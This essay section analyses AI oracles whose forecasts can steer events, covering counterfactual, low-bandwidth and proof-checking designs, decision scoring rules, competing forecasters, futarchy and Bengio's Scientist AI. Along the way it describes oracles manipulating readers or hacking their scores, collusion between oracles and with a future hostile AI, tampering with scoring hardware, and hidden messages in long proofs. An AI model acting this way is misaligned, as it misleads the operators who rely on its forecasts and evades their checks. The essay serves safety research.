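Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody read the forecasts, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If people did read them, investors and customers reacted, and each company earned 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the network's forecast. The network learned only from the forecasts that nobody read.

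One of the companies earns 6 when nobody reads the forecast, so the trained oracle forecasts 6. Publishing that number raises the profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. For a published forecast p to be correct, it would have to satisfy p = 4.2 + 0.6p, which gives 10.5.

| | Forecast | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody reads the oracle's forecast | 6 | 6 |
| People read the oracle's forecast | 6 | 7.8 |
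| People read the self-consistent forecast | 10.5 | 10.5 |

The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones. Under the experiment's formula, each published forecast falls short by 30% of the profit the company would make if nobody read the forecast, a typical error of about 4.4 across the 26 companies.

The experiment shows the design's drawbacks but not what it prevents, because profits follow exactly from the forecasts and there is no uncertainty for a forecaster to reduce. An oracle rewarded for its published forecasts would report 10.5 for this company and be right.

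*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* objects that the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". If a founder asks about her start-up's chances, she and her investors will read the reply, so a forecast that assumes nobody reads it rests on a false premise. The operator can avoid misleading her by labelling the number as the chance of success if nobody had seen a forecast. The statement is then true, but she still has to work out her chances now that she and her investors have seen it.

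When people ask for a warning, they often want to know what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks wants self-defeating predictions, which lead people to prevent the predicted harm. In the riverside town, a counterfactual oracle would report an 80% chance of drownings, which is the chance if people stay at home, and the mayor would evacuate the town.

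Under the set-valued proposal, the AI would give the founder or the investors a range that covers both worlds. The simplest version applies when the outcome changes smoothly with the forecast, a higher forecast never lowers the outcome, and announcing a range never has a more extreme effect than announcing some number within it. The range then runs from the outcome without a forecast to the fixed point that repeated correction would reach from there. For the company, the range is 6 to 10.5. If investors settled on 8, the profit would be 9, which is also in the range.

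The range can leave out forecasts that would also have come true. Suppose the start-up has a 40% chance if the oracle is silent, and that forecasts of 10%, 80% and 90% would each come true. Correcting the forecast from 40% leads down to 10%, so the founder would hear "10% to 40%" and not learn that a forecast of 90% would also have come true.

### Armstrong's simpler versions

Armstrong later showed that the design works without a reward. A sequence predictor reads a record of past observations and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts text. The operator hides some of its predictions at random and marks those cases in the record. To get a counterfactual forecast, the operator asks the predictor to continue the record as though the next case were marked. Asking again without the mark gives a forecast that accounts for the effect of people reading it. The gap between the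 two forecasts, which is 4.5 for the company, indicates how far the answer could move events.

He also compared four simple oracles in a simulation where each forecast, a number from −5 to 5, influenced the outcome. The average outcome matched the forecast at −2 and 4, but outcomes were much more scattered around 4. Forecasts in a tiny region around 2.5 got a perfect score, to represent forecasts that tricked people or hacked the scoring.

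| How the oracle chose its forecast | Where it settled | Average squared error if published |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged past outcomes, ignoring its own influence | 4 in 69% of runs, −5 in the rest | 16 or 9 |
| Tried 11 whole numbers and kept the best | −2 or −3, about equally often | 1 |
| Tried 101 numbers and kept the best | 2.5 | 0 |
| Learned only from hidden forecasts | 1 | 2 |

The oracle with the perfect record cheated by forecasting 2.5. The oracle limited to whole numbers avoided this trick only because 2.5 is not a whole number, so a short list of allowed answers protects people only if the harmful answer isn't on it. The counterfactual oracle gained nothing from forecasting 2.5, since a forecast that nobody reads can't trick anyone. Its forecast of 1 was correct on average for the cases where the forecast was hidden, but by Armstrong's formulas, publishing it would have raised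 the average outcome to 2.

### Living through the hidden cases

When the draw hides an answer, people have to do without it, so the riverside town would get no warning of one flood in a hundred. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid the operator to consult a second oracle then, because the first oracle would be forecasting a world where people had read the second one's answer.

Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to break this rule. People want answers to all their questions, so they will ask again in different words, and the answers to related questions can reveal a hidden answer. The oracle would then influence the cases used to score it. They also consider the training slow and expensive, because the oracle learns nothing from the answers that people read.

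When an answer is hidden, there must also be an outcome to score it against. Armstrong told entrants in a contest for good oracle questions that each question must include an automated way of checking the answer. If an operator asks whether a medical treatment will work, the reply is useful only if doctors test the treatment whenever the draw hides the reply.

*Contest*, his 2019 announcement of the $1,000 prize, gives the example of choosing among a million research projects. The oracle predicts which project would beat its rivals most consistently. The operator commits to funding two random projects for a year if the answer stays hidden, then comparing them. However, if the operator can score the answer only when the random pair includes the predicted project, only one hidden answer in 500,000 can be scored on average.

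Other questions need no special effort. One entrant suggested asking the AI for the posts that researchers would rate most highly on an AI safety forum in some future period. If the draw hides the answer, the operator waits for people to write the real posts, then measures how similar the AI's answer is to them.

Rare disasters are the hardest case. If the draw hides 1% of answers, and a disaster follows one question in a thousand, only one question in 100,000 gives the oracle a scored disaster to learn from. The operator could always show answers about dangerous matters so that nobody misses a warning. But if the oracle recognised those questions, its answers to them would not affect its reward, and the argument for expecting good answers would no longer apply.

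Developers can hide fewer answers by training the system mostly on old questions and using hidden cases only to keep up with changes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* goes further and erases answers only in the model of the world that the system uses for planning. The system works out which answer would be best if nobody read it, but the operator reads every real answer, so no town loses its warning. However, the method depends on how well the model represents a world where nobody reads the answer, and there are no hidden cases to test that.

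### When there is more than one oracle

Suppose two companies each run a counterfactual oracle, and each company hides 1% of its oracle's answers at random, independently of the other. When the first company hides an answer, there is still a 99% chance that people read the second oracle's answer. Each oracle therefore has to forecast a world that reacts to the other's answers.

Rubi and Johannes describe two AI companies' oracles forecasting semiconductor prices in this way, and argue that the pair can agree only at a fixed point. In the example of the company that earns 6 if nobody reads the forecast, each oracle might forecast 4.2 plus 0.6 times the other's number. If one starts at 6, the other forecasts 7.8, the first revises to 8.9, the second to 9.5, and both approach 10.5. This makes their forecasts accurate but brings back the problem the design was meant to avoid. For the bank with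 three correct forecasts, the two oracles could settle on a 90% chance of a run.

A single draw that hid every oracle's answer at once would prevent this, but all the developers would have to take part and agree on what counts as an oracle. Many ordinary programs and people also make forecasts that others act on.

The oracle could instead forecast a world where it doesn't exist, but people in that world would want an oracle and might build one. It could also forecast a world where oracles are impossible, but that world may be too different from ours to be informative, and nobody knows how to produce scored cases from it.

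Rubi and Johannes also suggest a simple stand-in that always gives the same answer. The oracle then forecasts what would happen if people read that answer instead of its own. If the stand-in's answer for the company is 10, the oracle forecasts 4.2 + 0.6 × 10 = 10.2, and publishing this makes the profit 10.3. This forecast is much more accurate than the original 6, and the oracle still gains nothing by steering. However, someone has to choose the stand-in's answer, and for the bank that choice could decide which fixed point the published forecast moves towards.

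Armstrong also considered oracles that cooperate deliberately. A counterfactual oracle neither gains nor loses when people read its message, so it could fill that message with instructions for building an AI that would later reward another oracle. If the second oracle reasons the same way, both gain, though they have never communicated. Even an oracle that takes the other's behaviour as given, and so refuses to bargain, may do best to send such a message if the other has visibly committed to sending one.

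A commenter on *Contest* described a version that works across time. Suppose a hostile AI would take power next week if this week's oracle stayed silent. That AI could then control the outcome the oracle is trying to predict, and reward a forecast that had helped to create such an AI sooner. If an earlier oracle's forecast period overlaps with this one, the same bargain could extend to that oracle too, and so on back through decades.

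Commenters suggested making only short-range forecasts, or stopping all use of oracles after each erasure until the forecast period ends. Since erasures are rare, insurance could compensate customers for the interruption. These scenarios are thought experiments about systems far more calculating than any forecaster described so far, but they show that removing one oracle's own incentive to influence its readers isn't enough if something else can reward it for doing so.

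### Does the trained model follow the reward?

These arguments are all about what the reward favours, but a trained model may pursue something else. Dai originally thought that simple automatic scoring would rule out cheating. Alex Turner, another researcher, replied that the scoring happens on a physical computer, and a capable enough system could tamper with it even if no person reads the answer.

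Christiano answered that gradient descent would not train a model to do this, so the danger is what the finished model happens to pursue. A model that tries to predict correctly and a model that tries to get a good recorded score will behave the same way until one of them gets a chance to tamper. Dai then noticed that even the first model could reduce its error by changing the outcome. The operator would need a model that minimises its error while acting as if it had no influence over the outcome, which Dai calls "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

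Dai also warns that an oracle might give weight to the possibility that it is inside a simulation. A predictor judges explanations of its data partly by how well they fit. The data could come from the real world, or from a simulation that has matched the real world so far but will depart from it on some important question. Both explanations fit the past data equally well, so past scores can't show which is right.

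Suppose the oracle assigns a 1% probability to being in a simulation whose controllers will record the company's profit as 1,000 instead of 6. Its expected value for the profit is then 0.99 × 6 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 15.94. Someone who could guess which possibilities the oracle gives weight to could influence real forecasts by running simulations, or perhaps just by being likely to run them.

One proposed reply is to tell the oracle that it is the machine in this particular box and should give no weight to simulated worlds. This works only if developers can set the model's starting assumptions directly, which they can't do with a model trained in the usual way. A simulation could also include the same instruction. The real profit would eventually turn out to be about 6, showing that the explanation was false, but by then people might already have acted on a harmful answer.

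The argument is about how an ideal predictor might weigh explanations, and Dai offers no experiment in which a trained model did this. The argument applies to predictors in general, so hiding answers neither causes nor solves the problem. Dai also raises a more ordinary version, in which a hostile government or AI takes control of the source that supplies the outcomes. An oracle that expected this would forecast whatever the new controllers would record.

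### A short list of answers

With a low-bandwidth oracle, people read every answer, but the operator decides in advance what the answers can be. The oracle might answer only yes or no, or name one company from a list. An operator who wants more general answers could estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only answers shorter than that.

A short list of allowed answers limits how much more likely the oracle can make any outcome than a machine that picks from the list at random. With 32 allowed answers, the random machine gives each answer one time in 32, so the oracle can make an outcome at most 32 times as likely as the random machine does. An outcome with a one-in-a-million chance under random answers therefore has at most about a one-in-31,000 chance with the oracle. The limit gives little protection when the outcome is already fairly likely under random answers,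 as with a bank run that a plain "yes" could start.

Armstrong and O'Rourke require an oracle's reward to depend on only one answer, because an oracle with a stake in later questions could give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Using several oracles can have the same effect. If an operator thinks it is safe to let an oracle choose from 32 possible answers but needs 1,024, one oracle could supply the first half of the answer and another the second. If the operator can check the first half before asking for the second, splitting the answer does not reduce safety. But if the operator can check only the complete answer, the two halves may form a dangerous message that increases both oracles' rewards.

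People hear the answer under this design, so it has to be limited to questions where hearing the answer makes little difference. Ideally, the correct answer doesn't depend on what people hear. Armstrong and O'Rourke also allow "top answer preserving" questions, whose best answer is the same whether or not the oracle speaks.

Suppose the oracle must name which of five shares will rise most next week. It scores 1 for naming the best performer, 0.75 for the second, and so on down to 0 for the worst. Without an announcement, share A would rise 10%, share B 7%, and the others less than 5%. If being named adds two percentage points, naming B lifts it only to 9%, so A is still the best answer. If being named adds four points, naming B lifts it to 11%, ahead of A. The oracle then gets full marks for naming either A or B, and its answer decides which of them rises most.

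The operator can also ask for judgements with no obvious right answer. To choose a research project, for example, the operator funds the one the oracle names and another picked at random, then rewards the oracle according to how much better its choice did. The operator's judgement of how well each project did can be entirely subjective, as long as the oracle can predict it. The reward then favours whatever project will impress the operator, which may not be the most valuable one.

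Sandfort, an entrant to the contest, proposed combining the two designs. The oracle picks from a short list, and the operator usually acts on the answer without scoring it. In the rare cases where the answer is hidden, the operator tries a random answer from the list and rewards the oracle only if it had picked the same one. The reward still favours the answer that works best, and the operator hardly ever has to judge a result.

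The operator could also run several such oracles in a row and stop at the first hidden answer. If the draw hides 1% of answers, the operator would see all ten answers in a series of ten about 90% of the time. But ten answers from a list of 32 can together carry a long message, so the length limit no longer offers much protection, and safety depends on hiding answers.

### Answers that a machine can check

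Restricting answers works better if a program can check them before anyone has to trust them. Yudkowsky presented the extreme version in an imaginary conversation between Alice, who keeps proposing tighter restrictions on an oracle, and Bob, who keeps finding flaws. They end up with an oracle that only writes proofs of theorems people have chosen in advance. The proofs start from the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. Nobody reads the proofs. A program checks each one and outputs 1 if it's valid and 0 if not, and thermite then destroys the checker.

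Bob agrees that this might be safe but calls it useless. Alice suggests asking whether there is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. Bob asks how that would save the world. He says the hard part in his own field is working out which theorems to prove.

The Riemann hypothesis now has a proof. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found it with the company's AI, Claude, and released it in November 2026. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

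Such a check guarantees that the theorem follows from the axioms, if the checker works and the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means. They don't have to know whether the system that wrote the proof was honest. Checking can also catch errors that people have missed. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, 2026) describes how AI agents produced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

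The guarantee doesn't cover everything people might take from a proof. A proof of seventeen million lines has plenty of room for a hidden message to a human reader, compared with almost none in a single digit. Even if the proof is valid, the theorem may leave out a property that people need. When Alice proposes letting the oracle suggest theorems about how to design an AI, Bob objects that it could slip in a design with a dangerous flaw.

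Forecasts can't get the same guarantee as proofs. Publishing a forecast can change whether the event happens, while a theorem's truth doesn't depend on whether anyone publishes the proof. A computer can check a proof immediately, but nobody can check a forecast until the outcome is known, and even then one bank run doesn't show whether 70% was the right probability. A program could verify that 70% follows from a mathematical model of the depositors, but it couldn't prove that the real depositors will behave like the ones in the model.

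## Can forecasts of each option guide a choice without steering it?

A conditional forecast is a forecast of what will happen if the operator takes a given action. The operator asks for one forecast per available action, compares them and chooses. The oracle in the flood example gave the mayor two conditional forecasts, an 80% chance of drownings if people stay and a 10% chance if they leave.

Hudson describes an intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose forecast chance of dying is above 70%. Patients of one type have a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. As with the mayor who evacuates at a threshold, no single forecast can be right for them. The forecast with the best expected score is exactly 70%, the closest the forecaster can get to 90% without triggering the care. It also leads to the most deaths, because these patients then don't get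 the extra care. With conditional forecasts, the forecaster can report 90% without the care and 20% with it, and both numbers stay correct whatever the doctors do.

However, the forecasts now determine which action the doctors take, and the doctors can score only the forecast for that action because they never see what would have happened under the other one.

Some decisions don't have this problem. Someone who asks an oracle whether to carry an umbrella will, whatever they choose, find out whether it rained, and can then score the advice. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) says the problem arises when the operator always follows the advice and sees only the result of the chosen action.

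### The forecast that nobody scores

Othman and Sandholm illustrated the problem in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010) with two actions, which could be a farmer planting wheat or planting barley. Wheat has a 50% chance of making a profit, and barley 25%. The farmer plants whichever crop has the better forecast, then pays the forecaster according to the logarithmic score for that crop.

| | Honest forecaster | Forecaster who talks down wheat |
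|---|---|---|
| Forecast for wheat | 50% | 20% |
| Forecast for barley | 25% | 25% |
| Crop the farmer plants | Wheat | Barley |
| Real chance of a profit | 50% | 25% |
| Expected score | −0.693 | −0.562 |

The forecaster isn't penalized for the false forecast, because the farmer doesn't plant wheat and so never scores it. The barley forecast is perfectly accurate, and scores better only because barley's failure is easier to predict. An auditor who compared forecasts with harvests over many years would find nothing wrong.

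In the intensive-care unit, the forecaster could claim that patients are more likely to die with the extra care than without it. Its expected score would rise from −0.500 to −0.325, and 90% of the patients would die instead of 20%.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule can prevent this if the operator always takes the action with the best forecast. A rule is symmetric if swapping the names of the outcomes doesn't change the scores. For example, a 75% forecast of a profit, followed by a profit, must score the same as a 75% forecast of a loss, followed by a loss. So an honest forecaster expects the same score for a crop with a 25% chance of a profit as for one with a 75% chance. The curve of expected scores for honest forecasts is bowl-shaped, so both scores are higher than the score for a 50% chance. The forecaster therefore expects a higher score if the farmer plants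 barley, with its 25% chance of a profit, instead of wheat, with its 50% chance.

A symmetric rule is attractive because the operator doesn't have to specify which outcomes are good. The proof assumes such a rule, a single forecaster, and an operator who always takes the action that looks best. Researchers have found a way around the proof's conclusion by dropping each of these assumptions.

### Sometimes taking the worse action

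In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) let the operator choose partly at random. They prove that every action must have some chance of being chosen if forecasters are to have a strict incentive to be honest about all of them, whichever one the operator favours. The operator then divides each score by the probability of choosing the action that was taken.

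Suppose the farmer plants the crop with the better forecast 95% of the time and the other crop 5% of the time. When the farmer plants the less favoured crop, the forecaster's score is multiplied by 20. This exactly offsets how rarely that happens, so the forecaster's expected score is the sum of its scores for both crops, whichever one it makes look better. That total is −1.255 if the forecaster is honest and −1.479 if it understates wheat's prospects.

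Chen and colleagues compare the operator to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. If some questions are more likely to be marked, students will neglect the others. The assistant can prevent this by giving every question some chance of being marked and weighting the less likely ones more heavily.

The drawback is that the operator must sometimes take an action that looks bad. A farmer can accept an occasional field of barley, but the doctors would have to withhold care from one patient in twenty. If they lowered that to one in a thousand, each score for that action would be multiplied by a thousand, and the forecaster would rarely get feedback on it. Hudson adds that people often can't commit to taking a terrible action at random, and may not know exactly how likely they are to choose it.

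Chen and colleagues point out that forecasters only have to believe the operator will choose this way. This helps the riverside town little, because it would have to deceive its oracle about whether it would ever leave people in the path of a flood.

### Paying with a share of the results

An operator willing to say which outcomes are good can give up symmetry instead. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. They show that a scoring rule rewards good recommendations and honest forecasts only if it works like selling the expert shares in the operator's project.

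Suppose one share pays $1 if the farmer makes a profit. The forecaster can buy any fraction of a share, and the price per share rises steadily from zero for the first sliver to $1 for the last. If it recommends wheat, which has a 50% chance of making a profit, it buys until the price reaches 50 cents. It then owns half a share, which cost 12.5 cents and is worth 25 cents on average, so it expects to gain 12.5 cents. If it recommends barley, which has a 25% chance, it buys a quarter of a share and expects to gain about 3 cents. The forecaster therefore recommends wheat, and the amount it buys shows that wheat has a 50% chance.

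This lets the farmer plant the best crop every time but provides less information. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the expected value of the recommended action, not about details such as the chance of a total crop failure. Rewarding accuracy about those would again favour actions with predictable results. With several experts, the operator must also prevent them from betting against the project, because an expert who profits from failure has a reason to give bad advice.

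The larger drawback is that the operator has to put a value on results. For the farmer, this can be the year's profit. For a decision about a hospital or a country, it requires the kind of judgement that people hoped to keep out of the machine by using oracles. The operator can wait and rate only the result that happens, but a forecaster rewarded according to those ratings gains from whatever makes them high. Hudson notes that the approach can fail if the result changes what the operator values or their ability to report it. A forecaster with a share in the results also has a direct stake in what its advice causes, as agents usually do.

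### Forecasters that compete

Hudson keeps the symmetric rule and the operator who always takes the best-looking action, but uses two or more forecasters. Each of them gives a forecast for every action. Once the operator knows the outcome, each forecaster earns its own score minus the average score of the others:

reward of forecaster i = s(pᵢ) − average of s(pⱼ) over the other forecasters

Here s is any symmetric, strictly proper scoring rule, and pᵢ is forecaster i's forecast for the action the operator took. The rewards always add to zero, so a forecaster can gain only by being more accurate than the others. If the operator takes a more predictable action, the others' scores rise too, and the subtraction cancels the gain.

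The operator also needs a way to combine conflicting forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the operator judges each action only by its most favourable forecast, and takes the action for which that forecast is best.

The proof works by finding a forecaster who would gain by being honest. Suppose two forecasters both give wheat a 20% chance, so the farmer plants barley and each forecaster earns zero. If one of them reports the true 50% instead, the farmer plants wheat, and the honest forecaster beats the other by 0.223. Now suppose both exaggerate barley's chance to 60%. If one of them reports the true 25% instead, the farmer still plants barley because of the other's forecast, and the honest forecaster beats the other by 0.253.

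An honest forecaster can never expect to earn less than zero, because no forecast scores better on average than the truth. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can gain by changing only its own forecasts. Since the rewards add up to zero, every forecaster must then expect to earn exactly zero. If a false forecast led the operator to a worse choice, another forecaster would have a chance to earn more than zero. Hudson concludes that in every equilibrium, the operator takes the best action and every forecaster is honest about it.

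The incentive to be honest is weaker for actions the operator doesn't take, because a forecaster may lose nothing by lying about them, though it gains nothing either. Competition limits this somewhat. If a forecaster is wrong enough about barley, a rival can persuade the farmer to plant it by predicting a better harvest, and then beat the first forecaster on accuracy when the crop comes in. An operator who wants firmer guarantees can choose at random among the actions they would be willing to take anyway. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this never requires giving a catastrophic action any chance of being chosen.

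Hudson also proves that, among symmetric rules, only those with this competitive form can achieve this for every set of preferences an operator might have, and infers that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The GRPO training method comes close, however, because subtracting the whole group's average score from each forecaster's score gives the same result, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the other forecasters' average.

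How well this works also depends on how precisely the operator describes the actions. Hudson imagines a diner who asks about each nearby restaurant without saying what they would order. The forecaster can still influence the meal, for instance by predicting that the diner won't enjoy it, which leads them to order something cheap. A more detailed list of actions leaves less room for such influence but can become very long. Hudson shows that the operator can search such a list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes about 20 comparisons for a million actions.

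### Testing the competition

Hudson tested the method in the simulated environment described earlier, where networks trained on an ordinary score had learned to steer. The environment had eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the real probabilities, and the decision-maker's preferences were also random.

Hudson trained other networks to compete. Some competed against a frozen copy that made identical forecasts. Others used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network, to produce two slightly different forecasts from the same network. Both kinds became more accurate across all eight actions, and the decision-maker's results kept improving after results with the ordinary score had levelled off.

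Hudson then used both methods to retrain networks that had already learned to steer. Competing against an identical copy worked about as well as blocking the gradient, as expected, since the two methods change the network in nearly the same way. The dropout version removed more of the steering and worked faster. Hudson speculates that when two forecasts for an action differ slightly, the more accurate forecaster gains if the decision-maker takes that action, which helps training correct old errors. The results were similar when Hudson averaged the forecasts, used the quadratic score or first trained the networks on past data.

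In these experiments, the incentive worked on small networks in an invented world. Hudson says the next step is to test it in more complex environments and on real-world data.

The proof also assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. If they don't, a forecaster can gain by steering the operator towards an option it understands better than its rivals do. Suppose two forecasters both know that wheat has a 50% chance of making a profit, but only one knows that barley has a 45% chance, while the other believes it has 10%. If both are honest, the farmer plants wheat and each forecaster scores zero. If the better-informed forecaster claims that barley has a 51% chance, the farmer plants barley, which lowers the chance of a profit by five percentage points, and that forecaster beats its rival by about 0.40 on average.

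Hudson considers this less of a concern when the same model produces all the forecasts, and the networks with dropout disagreed slightly but stayed honest. But using copies weakens another part of the proof, which treats the other forecasters' answers as fixed. If two copies receive the same question, each can expect the other to answer as it does. Both would then earn zero whatever they said, so the score would not penalise a false forecast that both gave.

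The copies couldn't raise their total reward by colluding, because it is always zero. The danger is that a model that favors barley for some other reason could recommend it without losing any reward. Training against a frozen copy doesn't reward this, because the copy can't change its answer in response, but the finished model might still reason this way. The operator could make collusion harder by using models from different developers, but those models would have learned different things, which brings back the problem of unequal knowledge.

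### What happens when we do it, and what it causes

Economists studied the same difficulties in markets before anyone studied them in AI. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which have a separate market for each action and refund all bets on the actions not taken. Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy.

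Decision markets are open to the same kind of false forecast. Chen and colleagues describe a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a 40% chance, but the last trader knows that solar's real chance is one third. If the trader says so, the company invests in wind and the trader earns nothing for correcting the solar forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar and the trader expects to earn 2/9 of a point for the correction.

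In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, Dynomight raises a different objection, which applies even if everyone bets honestly. Suppose Tesla's board is considering whether to fire Elon Musk, and traders expect a lower share price if it does. They might think firing him would hurt the company. But they might also think the board would fire him only if the company were already in trouble, or if the board's chair had turned against him and planned to do other damage. The price reflects what traders expect to see if the board fires him, which can differ from what firing him would cause. Dynomight credits the 2015 post *Prediction Markets are Confounded* with first making this point in full generality.

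Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. Traders buy contracts on each coin, and someone will flip the coin whose contract has the higher price. Contracts on that coin pay $1 for heads, and contracts on the other are refunded. Coin A is the better choice, but a contract on coin B can be worth more, because other traders may discover which kind of coin it is. If they discover that it always lands tails, the contract's price will fall, nobody will flip coin B, and the buyer will get a refund.

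Bolton Bailey, a user of the prediction-market site Manifold, ran this as an experiment and announced coin B's true nature a day before trading closed. *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate* reports that traders had bid coin B up to about 90% before the announcement.

The early price was a reasonable estimate of how often coin B would land heads if people ended up flipping it, but a bad guide for anyone who had to choose a coin at that moment. Waiting for the announcement gives an 83.6% chance of heads (59% plus 60% of the remaining 41%), so the arrangement leads to good decisions as long as nobody acts on the early price.

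In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that such prices can be biased, but only when new information arrives after traders set a price and someone then uses that information to decide. Operators can avoid this bias by letting people with inside information trade and by announcing the decision just before they make it. If they don't know when they will decide, they can run a market at each possible moment and include "wait" as an option. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that the two kinds of estimate differ only when the decision draws on information that the prices don't reflect.

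*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* disputes this with the example of a giant bronze bull in Times Square that would cost half a billion dollars. Traders who believe the market would approve the bull only when the economy is strong will take approval as a sign of a strong economy. They will then pay more for the contracts tied to approval, and the market will approve a harmful project. This can happen even if prices alone decide, because each trader holds only part of the information and approval reveals what the others know.

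The evidence for this argument is thin. The post cites Ford, which ran internal markets to predict which car features customers would like if the company tested them. Low and middling prices were far too high, perhaps because traders assumed that Ford would test only promising features. But Ford may have refunded some of these bets, which could also explain the prices. The Manifold newsletter calls the coin experiment artificial and describes another in which traders chose moves in rock-paper-scissors and beat their opponent 4–3, though they would have had an even chance of winning by picking moves at random.

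Choosing at random removes the bias, because a dice roll carries no information about the economy. But if the operator settles bets only after rare random choices, manipulating the price can be cheap. In an example from the bronze bull post, a contractor called Pork, Inc. bids up the market's estimate of its own work. The government chooses the firm by coin flip in 1% of cases and settles bets only in those cases. Otherwise, it usually hires the firm with the higher price. Pork wins the contract 79.2% of the time and risks its money only 0.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues' method counters this by giving the rare scores more weight.

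### What an operator should ask

The same distinction matters when an operator consults a single oracle. Suppose half the patients in another intensive-care unit are severely ill. The doctors can see which ones and give extra care only to them, but the oracle's data doesn't include which patients are severely ill.

| Chance of dying | Severely ill patients | Other patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
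| With extra care | 60% | 10% | 35% |
| Without extra care | 90% | 20% | 55% |

The care helps both groups. But only severely ill patients get it, so if the doctors ask how likely a patient is to die, the honest conditional forecasts are 60% with the care and 20% without it. Both forecasts will prove accurate. If the doctors mistook the difference for the effect of the care, they would stop giving it, and the overall death rate would rise from 40% to 55%.

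Competition between forecasters wouldn't correct this, because the unit would score them all on the same patients, and forecasts of 60% and 20% would score best. Forecasters need to report the effect of the care honestly, but the score rewards them for predicting what happens to the patients who receive it.

Based on Hanson's advice, the doctors could tell the oracle how ill each patient looks before asking for a forecast. If the oracle knows everything that the doctors will use to decide, and they decide as soon as they have its answer, their choice reveals nothing new about the patient. The conditional forecast then matches the effect of the care.

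This becomes harder when the operator wants to be able to overrule the oracle. Overruling is a sensible safeguard, but if the operator does it for reasons unavailable to the oracle, the choice again carries information that the forecast lacks. The operator can instead ask what would happen if a coin toss chose the action. The answer would describe the action's effect, but the operator can score it directly only by sometimes letting a coin toss decide.

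## Can a predictor be trained to have no stake in what its answers cause?

Hudson's competition compares forecasters with each other, which cancels the reward for steering events. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, wants to train a predictor without ever creating that reward. He leads research at LawZero, a nonprofit in Montréal that calls its design the Scientist AI.

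*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed the design as an alternative to AI agents. It would explain observations and answer questions, and people could use it for research or to check the actions of agents they don't trust. To keep its forecasts from influencing events, the paper suggested having it predict what would happen in an imagined world where it didn't exist or had no effect. This is close to a counterfactual oracle and has the same drawback, which is that the forecast describes a world its readers don't live in.

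In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio and colleagues now want the predictor to forecast the effects of its own answers, but they forbid any training that rewards it for those effects. In their design, a program first rewrites the training texts, developers then train the predictor on the rewritten texts, and finally a scaffold decides which answers to release.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

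A language model that learns to continue human text also learns how people persuade, deceive and pursue goals. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio said he thinks models pick up drives such as self-preservation partly in this way.

The rewriting stage, which LawZero calls contextualization, turns each text into a statement that is true even if the text is false. For example, the Flat Earth Society's website claims that the Earth constantly accelerates upward. The training data would record only that the society stated this in 2025. Only direct measurements, program outputs and proven theorems would enter the data as plain facts. Bengio says engineers can decide whether to treat entries as facts for a whole database at a time, without judging each statement.

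The predictor then has to explain why people made the claims they did. Whenever the data records that someone claimed X, the predictor must consider "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation, along with other factors such as that person's motives.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 similar banks are insolvent, and 40 of those attract posts from depositors saying so, as do 190 of the 950 sound banks. Such a rumour raises the chance that a bank is insolvent from 5% to 40 in 230, or about 17%. A thousand copies of the same post would barely raise it further, because they all repeat a single rumour.

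An operator could then ask whether the bank is insolvent, instead of what a depositor would say about it. The system learns what a factual statement looks like from mathematics and program outputs, and LawZero hopes it will learn to use the same form for politics or psychology, where verified answers are scarce. Bengio and colleagues expect this to work because one underlying fact can explain many texts, but they treat it as an assumption that developers must test. If nearly all the sources on a subject share a mistake, "X is true" could come to mean little more than "careful people say X".

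### Training on a fixed record

The 17% in the bank example is a Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from starting assumptions and a body of evidence. Bengio and colleagues want the predictor to approximate this probability for any factual statement that can be expressed in words, mathematics or code. The calculation starts with a wide range of causal models, which describe what causes what, and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. It then gives more weight to the models that best explain the data. Q(y | x) is the probability the predictor gives that y is true given x.

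The training loss, which measures the predictor's error, must be zero only when every answer matches the posterior. This removes the advantage a predictor usually gets from a more predictable world. For example, a predictor that gives 50% for a coin toss receives no penalty, because 50% is the right answer.

Nobody can look up the posterior for most questions, so training has to approach it indirectly, by penalising answers that contradict each other and poor explanations of the data. The paper describes what the loss and the rewriting program must achieve but does not give finished algorithms for them.

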